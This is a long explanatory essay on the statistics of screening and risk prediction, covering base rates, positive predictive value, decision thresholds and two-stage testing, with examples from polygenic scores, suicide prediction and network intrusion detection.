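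*Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) uses published results for 926 scores and 310 diseases to calculate the share of cases each score would detect. With the cutoff set so that 5% of unaffected people test positive, the median score detects 11% of cases. The figure is 12% for coronary artery disease and 10% for breast cancer. Only about a ninth of the published AUCs exceed 0.8, and most of those are for a few autoimmune diseases that depend heavily on variants in one region of the genome. Even with millions of variants, the typical score therefore performs about as well as a single cholesterol test.

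The researchers blame the way studies report their results. The same coronary scores give an odds ratio of 13 between the top and bottom 1% of people, 7 between the top and bottom 5%, and 4 between the top and bottom fifths, but the capture rate is 12% in all three cases. Hingorani makes a similar complaint about a company's graph of breast cancer risk, which showed only the highest 3% of scores, the lowest 3% and the middle 20%. He calculates that 72% of the cancers occurred in women the graph left out.

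Scores have improved slowly. Hingorani compares a coronary score from 2018 with its successor from 2023, which drew on more than 269,000 patients. Each additional SD multiplied the odds of disease by 1.49 in the older score and by 1.73 in the newer one. The 2023 researchers called this a significant improvement. In the two-curve model, one SD multiplies the odds by e^d, so the separation rose from 0.40 to 0.55 and the capture rate from 11% to 14%.

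Supporters say polygenic scores should be used alongside an ordinary risk assessment, but a reanalysis by Hingorani and colleagues found that they add little to one. It used a study by Sun and colleagues that modelled 100,000 people and 7,997 heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Conventional risk factors identified 60% of the events, with a false positive rate of 24%. Adding polygenic scores changed these figures to 61% and 23%. If everyone above the 10% risk cut-off took a statin, and this prevented a fifth of their events, adding the scores would prevent 17 more events, or one for every 5,882 people tested.

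Selective testing looks better. Sun and colleagues estimated that testing only people with a conventional risk between 5% and 10% would raise the number of prevented events from 957 to 1,029. Part of that gain probably comes from treating more people, since retesting those just below the cut-off can only move them into treatment. Critics reply that giving statins to all 100,000 would prevent 1,600 events without any genetic test.

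The case of breast cancer is similar. Hingorani describes a model by Huntley and colleagues of offering mammograms to the fifth of British women in their forties with the highest polygenic scores. This group would have 2,811 of the 7,533 breast cancers that occur in the age group each year, and screening it would avert an estimated 102 deaths. Lowering the starting age for all women from 50 to 48 would avert a similar number without first testing the DNA of more than four million women.

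A person's result can also depend heavily on which score is used. Abramowitz and colleagues, whose work Hingorani cites, applied 46 coronary scores to 170,000 people and found that the same person could be near the 5th percentile on one score and near the 95th on another. This weakens the case for selling results to individuals, even if the scores are useful for a population.

The dispute still matters for policy because England's ten-year health plan calls for population-wide polygenic scoring. The critics have a position of their own to defend, as Hingorani and Wald both favour offering preventive drugs by age. But anyone can repeat the arithmetic in their conversions, and the results are hard to reconcile with the larger claims made for polygenic scores. The figure of 5,882 tests per prevented event understates the possible benefit of testing, because it counts only heart disease and stroke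 when the same sample could be used for other diseases. Those other uses probably add little, however, while the typical score identifies only 11% of cases.

### Scores as a guide to cheap treatment

Doctors use a risk score to decide who should get a statin, not to diagnose heart disease. The score only has to identify people whose risk is high enough to justify taking a cheap and fairly safe drug, even if most of them would have stayed well without it. A score can do this without detecting 80% of future cases at a 5% false-positive rate.

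The figures from Sun and colleagues support this defence. Their conventional model flagged 26,722 people, and treating them would prevent 957 events, or one for every 28 people treated. Treating the same number of people chosen at random would prevent about 427, so the model more than doubles the benefit of each prescription even though it misses 40% of the events. Treating the people below the cut-off would prevent one event for every 114 treated.

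The defence also weakens one of Hingorani's arguments. For a hypothetical disease that affects 10% of people, he dismisses a typical polygenic score's PPV of 20% as too low to be useful. For heart attacks and strokes over ten years, a 20% risk would be twice the level at which British guidelines recommend a statin. A stronger argument against the score is that people it doesn't flag would still have a risk of 9.4%, barely below the 10% average.

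The cheaper and safer a treatment is, the less it matters who gets it. Hingorani and colleagues note that Britain's cut-off for statins fell from a 30% ten-year risk of coronary disease in 1997 to a 10% ten-year risk of coronary disease or stroke in 2016, as the drugs became cheaper and the evidence of their safety grew. They accept that finding a small high-risk group may be justified when treatment is scarce, expensive or harmful. But false alarms also do the most damage under those conditions, so a weak risk score is least helpful there.

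### The part that chance decides

Better data can improve an estimate of risk, but even a perfect estimate may leave most of the uncertainty about who will fall ill. Suppose doctors knew everyone's true ten-year risk of some disease, and these risks were spread evenly from 0% to 20%. Among 100,000 people there would be about 10,000 cases. The 5,000 people at greatest risk would have risks between 19% and 20%, so about 975 would fall ill. Screening only this group would therefore catch less than 10% of the cases. The risk estimates would have an AUC of 0.69, and no calculator could improve on them because they are already exact.

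Discrimination would improve only if people's true risks differed more. It would be perfect if some people had a risk of 100% and everyone else had a risk of zero. Otherwise, two people with the same true risk can have different outcomes purely by chance.

For each person and each year, the simulation by Wald and colleagues decides at random whether a heart attack or stroke occurs, with a probability equal to that person's Framingham risk. Annual Framingham screening ranks people by nearly the same risks, yet its AUC among people aged 40 to 89 was only 0.86. Missing risk factors can explain hardly any of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1, because the simulation includes no risk factors beyond those in the Framingham score.

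If 20 of 100 people with an estimated risk of 20% have a heart attack, the estimate was accurate for the group, but the count doesn't show how risk was distributed within it. Each person may have had a one-in-five chance, or 20 may have had diseased arteries that made a heart attack almost certain while the other 80 were safe. A scan might have found those 20 in advance in the second case, but not in the first, because there was no difference between patients yet to detect.

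## What a flag means when the harm is rare

Even a test far better than the risk scores described so far can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a test flags 90% of harmful cases and only 1% of harmless ones. Whether a flag is probably right still depends on how common the harm is among the cases the test checks.

### Bayes' theorem in odds

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of harmful cases to harmless ones. The test flags 90% of the first and 1% of the second, so the odds among flagged cases are 90 times the odds in the whole population. In general,

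odds after a flag = odds before × (capture rate / false positive rate)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the positive likelihood ratio. To convert odds to a probability, we divide the odds by one plus the odds. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, the odds are 1/999 before the test and 90/999 after a flag, so the PPV is 90/1,089, or 8.3%.

There is also a shortcut. The harmful flagged cases are the base rate times the capture rate, as a share of all cases, and the flagged cases are the flag rate. Therefore

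PPV = base rate × capture rate / flag rate

In the million-case example, this gives 0.1% × 34.5% / 5%, or 0.69%, the same as the count. The shortcut is useful because anyone who runs a screen can see its flag rate directly but has to investigate to find its false positive rate.

The table applies the test to a million cases at four base rates.

| Base rate | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | PPV | Risk of a case without a flag |
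|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 0.010% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.0010% |

Between the second row and the last, the number of false flags barely changes, while the number of correct ones falls to a hundredth of what it was. At a base rate of 0.1%, catching every harmful case would raise the PPV only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

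Bonifacio and Ziegler (2025), in *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection*, use a test with the same two rates to illustrate screening for early type 1 diabetes, which about 0.4% of people have. Among a million people, the test would correctly flag 3,600 and wrongly flag 9,960, for a PPV of 27%. They therefore recommend repeat tests before diagnosis.

The same result can also mean very different things for two people. *Modelling Population Genetic Screening in Rare Neurodegenerative Diseases* (Spargo, Iacoangeli and colleagues, 2025) models a DNA test for the mutation that causes Huntington's disease, with a capture rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 10%. A positive result raises the probability of having the mutation from 50% to 91% for someone whose parent carries it, but only from 0.04% to 0.4% for a random member of the public.

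### Why test-set precision does not carry over

Developers often test a classifier on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because a random sample would contain very few harmful ones. The precision they measure is therefore the PPV at a base rate of about 50%, as in the first row of the table.

The odds formula converts precision on a balanced set to precision in use. On a balanced set, the odds of harm before a flag are 1 to 1, so the odds after a flag equal the likelihood ratio. A precision of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 19. Where one case in 1,000 is harmful, the odds before a flag are 1 to 999. The odds after a flag would then be 19 to 999, which is a precision of 1.9%.

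Edgcomb and colleagues tested an algorithm on 600 children from emergency departments, 47% of whom had harmed themselves, and 90% of its flags were correct. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which includes this study, puts the yearly rate of self-harm at 2.1% in studies that follow whole groups of patients. At that base rate, about 18% of the algorithm's flags would be correct.

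Training on balanced data distorts the risk estimates too. If a model trained on an even split of harmful and harmless examples, and well calibrated to that split, gives a case a 50% probability of harm, then the case's features are equally common in both groups. Its real probability of harm is therefore just the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, an output of 90% corresponds to a risk of about 0.9%. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found that the developers of 41 had rebalanced their data in a similar way, but had corrected the resulting probabilities for only one of them.

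These conversions assume that the capture and false positive rates stay the same outside the test set, but both depend on the mix of cases and often change with it. If a classifier catches 95% of blatant harmful cases and 40% of subtle ones, its capture rate is 84% on a test set where four-fifths are blatant and 51% in a population where four-fifths are subtle. The false positive rate can change even more. Suppose the classifier flags 0.1% of plainly harmless cases and 30% of harmless cases that look suspicious. Its false positive rate is 0.1% on a test set with no suspicious-looking cases, but 0.7% in use if such cases make up just 2% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then get seven times as many false alarms as they planned for.

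Spittal and colleagues' results for self-harm fit this pattern. The algorithms captured 82% of cases in case-control studies, where researchers select people who harmed themselves and a comparison group who didn't. They captured 46% in cohort studies, which follow a group without selecting people by outcome. Part of the gap reflects stricter thresholds in the cohort studies, because their false positive rate was also lower, at 5% instead of 9%. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was also lower in the cohort studies, at 0.80 compared with 0.93. The studies also covered different patients, so their design may not explain all of the remaining difference.

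### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

An intrusion detection system searches a computer network's logs for signs of an attack. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out how rarely such a system must raise false alarms to be useful. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers each day write a million audit records, which are log entries of system events. Two intrusions occur per day and each leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 records in a million, or 0.002%, come from intrusions.

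With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that missed nothing would be right in two-thirds of its alarms, and one that caught 70% of intrusions would be right in 58%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, even the detector that missed nothing would be right in only about 2% of its alarms. The test in the table above, which has a false alarm rate of 1%, would be right in 0.2%.

Axelsson explained in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) why he wanted at least half of the alarms to be real. The site has one security officer, who probably has other duties. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though nobody had tested this with computer security staff. He also compared his requirement with published tests of detectors. Several had false alarm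 rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close to meeting it, but he left open whether they would do so outside the tests. When testers tried new kinds of attack on one group of detectors, the capture rates fell sharply. The false alarm rates did not rise, and Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had kept the ordinary traffic the same.

His base rates were guesses and the detectors are more than 25 years old, but the calculation doesn't depend on either. It also shows that someone has to decide what counts as a case in a computer network. That choice is easy to overlook in medicine, where a case is nearly always a person.

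Suppose the site has 25 users who log in a total of 200 times a day, and each intrusion occurs in one session, on a different user's account. On the same day, 0.002% of records, 1% of sessions and 8% of users are harmful. A detector with a 90% capture rate and a 1% false positive rate for whichever unit it judged would have a PPV of 0.2% for records, 48% for sessions and 89% for users.

Counting flagged users instead of flagged records does not improve a detector, because each user produces about 40,000 records a day and each record is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a detector judges records one at a time, catches all 20 bad ones and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the rest. It flags about 30 records a day, 20 of them correctly. But if the ten false alarms fall at random, they will affect about eight innocent users, in addition to the two whose accounts were attacked. Two-thirds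 of the flagged records are genuine, but only about one in five flagged users had an account that was attacked. A manager who relied on the first figure and suspended every flagged account would mostly suspend the wrong people.

Axelsson treated ten records as one event but didn't consider the choice settled. If a detector needs a whole session to recognise an attack, failing to flag it after ten records isn't a miss, so the capture rate also depends on what counts as one event.

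### Predicting suicide

Suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients, and researchers have spent decades trying to predict it. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies of 315,309 patients, of whom 3,114 died by suicide. Each study combined at least two risk factors to identify a high-risk group, and the average follow-up was about five years.

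The odds of suicide were 4.8 times as high in the high-risk groups as among the other patients. Yet only 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The high-risk groups included 56% of the suicides and 21% of the survivors, so 44% of suicides were in the lower-risk groups. Studies published since 2000 did no better than older ones.

Odds ratios in the individual studies ranged from about 1 to 37, so the averages are a rough guide. Large and colleagues also found signs that weak results had gone unpublished, and adjusting for this lowered the average odds ratio to 3.2. However, if hospitals prevented some suicides by watching high-risk patients more closely, the ratings were more accurate than they appear.

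Health services then turned to statistical models that draw on millions of medical records. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 of these models from 17 cohort studies with more than 14 million participants. Most had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but most had a PPV for death by suicide of 1% or less.

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a 2018 study by Simon and colleagues, used one of the better-known models to score visits to American mental health clinics. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of the suicide attempts in the next 90 days and 48% of the suicides. The PPV was 5.4% for attempts and 0.26% for deaths. Because the flag rate was the same for both and the capture rates were similar, this twentyfold difference comes almost entirely from attempts being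 more common. By the shortcut formula, about one visit in 160 preceded an attempt, and one in 3,700 preceded a death.

The period of the prediction matters for the same reason. A clinician deciding whether to send a patient home wants to know about the next few days, and few people die in so short a time. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) combined the rates from Large and colleagues with published suicide rates among patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital. They estimated about 77 false positives for each correct prediction over a year, 660 over a week and 4,600 over a day. These are modelled figures, and the last is very rough. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* tested a newer kind of model on US veterans and found the same pattern in real outcomes. The 5% of patients with the highest scores included 41%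 of the suicides within a week and 45% of those within 180 days, but the PPV was 0.19% for the week and 1.6% for the 180 days.

Machine learning hasn't improved prediction much. In the cohort studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled, the algorithms identified 45% of suicides with a false positive rate of 5%, and their PPV was 6%. Their likelihood ratios were mostly between 6 and 10. With a ratio of 10, the PPV for suicide within a year would be 0.1% in the general population and 17% among people discharged from hospital after self-harm. In that second group, 16% self-harm again within a year, and the PPV for repeat self-harm would be 66%. The reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, so true performance may be worse.

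Clinicians' own judgement is no better. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues in which 70% of the patients who harmed themselves after treatment had been rated as not at risk. NHS England's guidance calls this a "low-risk paradox". According to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, staff had judged 80% of the mental health patients who died by suicide to be at low risk at their last contact.

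Staff ratings can contain real information even when most suicides occur among patients rated low-risk. If staff rate 95% of their patients as low-risk and 80% of the suicides are in that group, then by the share formula the other 5% have almost five times the risk of the low-risk group.

According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advised staff in 2022 not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or goes home. It advised them to ask instead what each person needs to stay safe. Spittal and colleagues saw no reason for machine learning to change this advice.

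Seyedsalehi and colleagues disagree with NICE's advice, pointing out that the evidence review behind it included only two studies and that five models have since performed well when researchers tested them on new patients. Understaffed services have to set priorities, and without a model they rely on clinicians' impressions. Neither side claims that the models have a high PPV, but NICE's critics argue that a low one may be enough if the response is inexpensive. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an estimate that safety planning and phone calls could be cost-effective at a PPV for suicide of 0.07%.

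NICE has good reason to oppose using a low-risk label to refuse care when around half of the suicides are among people with that label. The case against using a score to offer some people extra care is weaker, as long as everyone else still gets proper care.

### What a missing flag is worth

Low-risk labels reassure people partly because they are nearly always right. In Simon and colleagues' study, whichever cut-off was used, at least 99.4% of the visits below it were followed by no suicide attempt within 90 days, and at least 99.9% by no suicide. This share is the negative predictive value. But only about one visit in 3,700 preceded a suicide, so a model that flagged nobody would have had a negative predictive value of 99.97% for suicide.

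Axelsson found the same with intrusions. The probability that an unflagged record is harmless stays close to 100% whatever share of intrusions the detector catches, because 99.998% of all records are harmless.

We can measure what a negative result adds by comparing the risk before and after it. The odds formula works here too, with the negative likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful cases the test misses divided by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. For the test that catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, the ratio is about 0.1, so a negative result cuts the risk to about a tenth. That is a real improvement, even though at a base rate of 0.1% it only raises the chance of being harmless from 99.9% to 99.99%. The suicide algorithms in Spittal and colleagues' cohorts had a ratio of about 0.6, so someone just discharged after self-harm, with a 2% risk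 of suicide in the next year, would still have a risk of about 1.2% after a negative result.

### Base-rate neglect

Axelsson admitted that the arithmetic had surprised him too, and psychologists have found that it surprises most people. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each described an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the other group the reverse. The two groups gave almost the same answers, ignoring the mix in the pool, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Even when a sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession, people put the chance at about half.

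Medical training does not prevent this mistake. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. How likely is it that someone who tests positive has the disease? The most common answer was 95%, given by 27 people. Only 11 gave the right answer of about 2%. The question left out the capture rate, which may have confused some people, but even with a perfect capture rate the probability is no more than 2%.

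The wrong answer is another case of the confusion of the inverse, and the wording of the question makes it more likely. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage proposed using counts instead of percentages. In one of their problems, on breast cancer screening, 1% of women have cancer, and the test flags 80% of them and 9.6% of the others. As counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, and the test flags 8 of them and 95 of the 990 without it. So 8 of the 103 women flagged, or about 8%, have cancer.

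Counts like these are called natural frequencies, and they help because they already include the base rate. The 95 false positives outnumber the 8 correct ones only because there are 99 times as many healthy women as women with cancer, and a reader given the counts doesn't have to remember to multiply by that. Writing "80 out of 100 women with cancer" would not have the same effect, because it uses a new group of 100 that leaves out the base rate.

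In the 1995 experiments, people reasoned correctly in 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% of those with natural frequencies. A later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found a similar gap at lower rates, about 4% for percentages and 24% for natural frequencies. Natural frequencies help a good deal, but most people still get the answer wrong, so it is safer to print the PPV next to the flag than to expect the reader to work it out.

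### When ignoring the test gives fewer errors

In *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores* (1955), the American psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen warned their colleagues against ignoring base rates. They compared a test with the simplest alternative, which for a rare harm is to call every case harmless.

If b is the base rate, the lazy rule is wrong about every harmful case, so its error rate is b. With a capture rate of c and a false positive rate of f, the test misses b(1 − c) and wrongly flags (1 − b)f. It makes fewer errors in total only if

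b / (1 − b) > f / c

which is the same as saying that correct flags outnumber false ones, or that the PPV is above 50%.

One of their examples was a questionnaire for army recruits that identified 55% of those who would adjust badly to service and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. About 5% of recruits adjusted badly. The questionnaire would classify 80% of recruits correctly, while an officer who ignored it and passed everyone would classify about 95% correctly.

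A test might catch 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. Using it leads to fewer errors than ignoring it only when more than 1.1% of cases are harmful. At a base rate of 0.1%, using the test leads to 10,090 errors in a million cases, while ignoring it leads to 1,000. For the high-risk categories in Large and colleagues' meta-analysis, the suicide rate would need to be above 27% for using them to lead to fewer errors than ignoring them.

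Meehl and Rosen's condition counts a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad, which hardly anyone who screens for suicide or cancer would accept. A test that fails the condition can still be worth using if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but its accuracy can't be the reason for using it.

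## What to do with a flag, and when to test again

How good a flag has to be depends on what people do next. A PPV of 0.7% could never justify surgery or an arrest, but it may be enough to justify a phone call. *Estimating the cost effectiveness of screening tests* (Torgerson and Reid, 1997) argues that judging screens against a fixed list of criteria is unhelpful, since hardly any test meets them all. It recommends looking at trade-offs instead, such as how many extra false alarms a test produces for a higher capture rate.

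### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a flagged case is harmful, which is the PPV. Let B be the average benefit of acting on a harmful case, and C the cost of acting on a harmless one. On average, acting on a flag gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger than the loss when

p > C / (B + C)

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the same threshold for medical treatment. They note that the ratio of C to B is usually subjective and differs between doctors and between patients. B also has to allow for actions that don't always work, so if a review stops only half of the harms it examines, B is half the value of stopping one.

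In the running example, the screen flags 49,655 harmless cases and 345 harmful ones, so acting on the flags is worthwhile only if B is at least 144 times C. If a false alarm takes up five minutes of a reviewer's time, acting on a harmful case must be worth at least 12 hours of that time. Many serious harms easily meet that condition. Far fewer would meet it if every flag led to someone's bank account being closed.

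There are 1,449 harmless ordinary cases for each harmful one, so when B is more than 1,449 times C, acting on every case is worthwhile, flagged or not. The flag helps us choose whom to act on only when B is between 144 and 1,449 times C. The estimate that safety planning could be cost-effective at a PPV for suicide of 0.07% implies that B is about 1,400 times C.

### Net benefit and decision curves

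Comparing two screens requires a measure that counts both their correct flags and their false ones. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed one called net benefit:

net benefit = (correct flags − false flags × C/B) / all cases

The false flags are converted into the same unit as the correct ones so that they can be subtracted. The table gives the resulting net benefit per million cases in the running example. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

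| B as a multiple of C | Act on flagged cases | Act on every case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −152 | −8,990 |
| 200 | 97 | −3,995 |
| 1,000 | 295 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 320 | 501 |

A score of 97 means that the screen is worth as much as finding 97 harmful cases without a single false alarm.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which a test that looks useful does slightly worse than no test. Of 100 men with raised PSA, 25 have an aggressive prostate cancer. A new marker flags 72 of the men, including 22 of those with cancer. If doctors biopsied only the flagged men, they would spare 25 men a needless biopsy but miss three cancers.

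A doctor willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. The three missed cancers then count as much as 27 needless biopsies, so this doctor should ignore the marker and biopsy everyone. A doctor who would do no more than five biopsies per cancer should use the marker.

People disagree about the ratio, so Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit across a range of action thresholds as a decision curve. A screen is worth using at the thresholds where its curve is above the curves for acting on everyone and acting on nobody.

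Rousson and Zumbrunn drew these curves for 4,658 people from the Framingham heart study, 30% of whom died of coronary disease within 30 years. In this deliberately simplified example, a model that used only cholesterol was better than either treating everyone or treating nobody for thresholds between about 15% and 35%. Adding age, sex, weight and blood pressure raised the upper limit to about 50%. They then fixed the larger model's cut-off at 30.6%, the value with the highest sum of capture rate and specificity. This cut-off was worse than treating everyone for doctors whose own threshold was much lower, and worse than treating nobody for doctors whose threshold was much higher.

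Vickers and colleagues mention a British comparison of heart-risk calculators in which the Framingham equations had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used cut-off, so patients would have done at least as well if their doctors had treated nobody.

### Number needed to screen

The number needed to screen is how many people a programme must screen over a given period to prevent one death or other adverse event. Rembold (1998) proposed this measure in *Number needed to screen*, and net benefit does not show it. It equals 1 divided by the reduction in absolute risk. If screening cuts deaths from a disease by a fifth, the number needed to screen is 100 when the disease would otherwise kill 5% of people, and 10,000 when it would kill 0.05%.

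No large trial had tested whether cholesterol screening prevents deaths, so Rembold used a treatment trial to estimate how many people must be screened to prevent one death. Treating 126 people with high cholesterol for 4.3 years prevented one death, equivalent to treating about 108 people for five years. About 26% of people in an American survey had high cholesterol that was not under control, so finding 108 such people means screening about 418. For mammography, 2,451 women in their fifties needed to be screened for five years to prevent one death from breast cancer.

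The cholesterol figure is optimistic, since it assumes that everyone the screen identifies takes the drug as reliably as trial volunteers do. Unlike the other figure, it is for deaths from any cause, and neither mammography nor bowel cancer screening had significantly reduced those.

For any screen,

number needed to screen = 1 / (base rate × capture rate × share of flagged harms prevented)

If acting on a flag prevents half of the harms in the running example, we have to screen about 5,800 cases and act on about 290 of them to prevent one harm. The number needed to screen leaves out the harm done by false alarms, so a programme can have a low number and still do more harm than good.

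### A second test for the flagged cases

When a PPV is too low for the intended response, the usual remedy is to test the flagged cases again with a slower, more accurate test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for example, uses a two-stage classifier to screen the actions of AI agents. Suppose a second test flags 90% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to the risk feature.

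| | Second tests run | Harms found | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk feature alone | 0 | 345 | 49,655 | 0.7% |
| Second test on flagged cases | 50,000 | 310 | 497 | 38% |
| Second test on all cases | 1,000,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

Using the feature first saves 950,000 tests and raises the PPV from 8% to 38%. It also misses about 590 harms that the second test would have caught among the ordinary cases.

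The first stage therefore needs a high capture rate more than a high PPV, and the people it flags have to take the second test. Bonifacio and Ziegler think that using genetic risk to choose which children to test for early type 1 diabetes can work only if the genetic stage selects a large share of children and most of them return for the second test. In one attempt, fewer than 10% returned.

Whether to run the second test on the ordinary cases as well depends on its cost. If B is 100 times C, acting is worthwhile above a risk of about 1%. A positive result multiplies the odds of harm by 90, and a negative one cuts them to about a tenth. If a case's risk is below about 1 in 9,000, even a positive result would leave it under 1%, so testing is pointless. If its risk is above about 9%, even a negative result would leave it over 1%, so we should act without testing. Pauker and Kassirer derived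 formulas for both limits in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

The risks for flagged cases (1 in 145) and ordinary cases (1 in 1,450) both lie between these limits, so if the test were free, we should run it on everyone. But the average gain from testing an ordinary case is only about 5% of C, the cost of a false alarm, compared with 61% for a flagged case. If the test costs between 5% and 61% of C, it makes sense to test only the flagged cases.

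### Errors that two tests share

The PPV of 38% assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Harmless cases with the risk feature often look suspicious on the second test too. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, it would produce 4,966 false alarms and the PPV would fall to about 6%.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this effect can be when doctors repeat the same test. It uses records of 1,309 patients in Oxford who had symptoms and took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test flagged 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without it. The second test wrongly flagged 63 of those 129 again, compared with about 13 if it had made errors at the same rate but independently.

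Among patients who tested positive twice, 8 of 71 had cancer, a PPV of 11%. If the two tests' errors had been independent, the PPV would have been nearly 40%. The second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed, although ten cancers are too few to measure a capture rate well. A harmless condition that bleeds could cause a positive result both times, so repeating the test would not distinguish it from cancer.

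*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is worse than usual at finding cases the first has missed. Shared errors therefore reduce the number of harms lost by using the feature first, because the second test would have missed more of them anyway. If the second test could catch only half of the harms among ordinary cases, using the feature first would lose about 330 of them instead of 590.

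The best protection against repeating a false positive is to change whatever might have caused the first one. In the Bavarian programme that Bonifacio and Ziegler describe, a child must have at least two of the antibodies linked to type 1 diabetes to be diagnosed. The programme confirms them with a different laboratory method, because false signals tend to be specific to one method, and with a second blood sample, in case someone mishandled the first. It diagnosed 569 of 203,354 children, or 0.28%. A single test with a false positive rate of 1% would have wrongly flagged about 2,000.

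Repeating a screen can also catch harms that develop later. Bonifacio and Ziegler estimate that antibody testing at age three would identify about 35% of the children who get type 1 diabetes by 18, while testing at two, six and ten would identify about 80%.

### Waiting for repeated signals

A network monitor can often collect more evidence by waiting. Attackers commonly begin with a port scan, trying many addresses on a network to find a vulnerable server. Most attempts fail because the attacker doesn't know which addresses are in use, but an ordinary user's connection sometimes fails too.

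In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) describe a program that keeps a running score for each outside computer. They assume that 80% of a scanner's connection attempts fail and 20% of a legitimate user's do. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that the computer is a scanner by four, and each success divides them by four. The program raises an alarm when the total multiplier reaches 99 and clears the computer when it falls to 1/99. Three failures in a row multiply the odds by 64 and four by 256, so an alarm takes at least four attempts.

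At a large American laboratory, the method took an average of four connection attempts to catch all 122 scanners that the existing system had found, while the existing system waited for 20. The new method wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 benign computers, or 1.2%. However, the researchers had partly relied on failed connections to decide which computers were benign, and they admit their argument is nearly circular.

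The PPV was 99.8%, but mainly because malicious computers outnumbered benign ones five to one in this test. If only one computer in 1,000 were a scanner, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 8%. Waiting longer can make up for a low base rate. With one scanner in 1,000 computers, five failures in a row raise the probability that a computer is a scanner to about 50%, and seven raise it to 94%.

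These calculations assume that each failure is new evidence, but often it isn't. Of the 33 false alarms, 29 came from web crawlers, which follow many broken links, and from proxies, which pass on traffic for many users. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection* (2011) found that false alarms increased when services on a network came and went, because legitimate users kept trying addresses that no longer worked. Keeping an up-to-date map of the services removed 29% of the false alarms in one dataset and 77% in another.

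Waiting also gives a real attacker more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the length of the wait as something to optimise. In its simulations, a simple rule for choosing the waiting time did better than acting on a fixed number of alarms. But such a rule helps little against an attacker who can do all the damage in one step.

Sometimes it is better not to respond to early signals. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) models a computer system with three possible states and three possible responses. In this model, even with perfect detectors, responding partway through an intrusion can be worse in the long run than resetting the system now and then.

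### Matching the response to the PPV

A screen can trigger different responses to different flags. A company might log a suspicious action, warn the user, ask a person to approve the action, block it, or report the user to the authorities. Stronger responses prevent more harm but do more damage when the flag is wrong.

The values below are invented for illustration. Preventing a harm for certain is worth 1,000 points, so a response that prevents 60% of harms has a B of 600.

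| Response | B | C | PPV needed to beat doing nothing | PPV needed to beat the next milder response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 20 | 0.02 | 0.1% | |
| Warn | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
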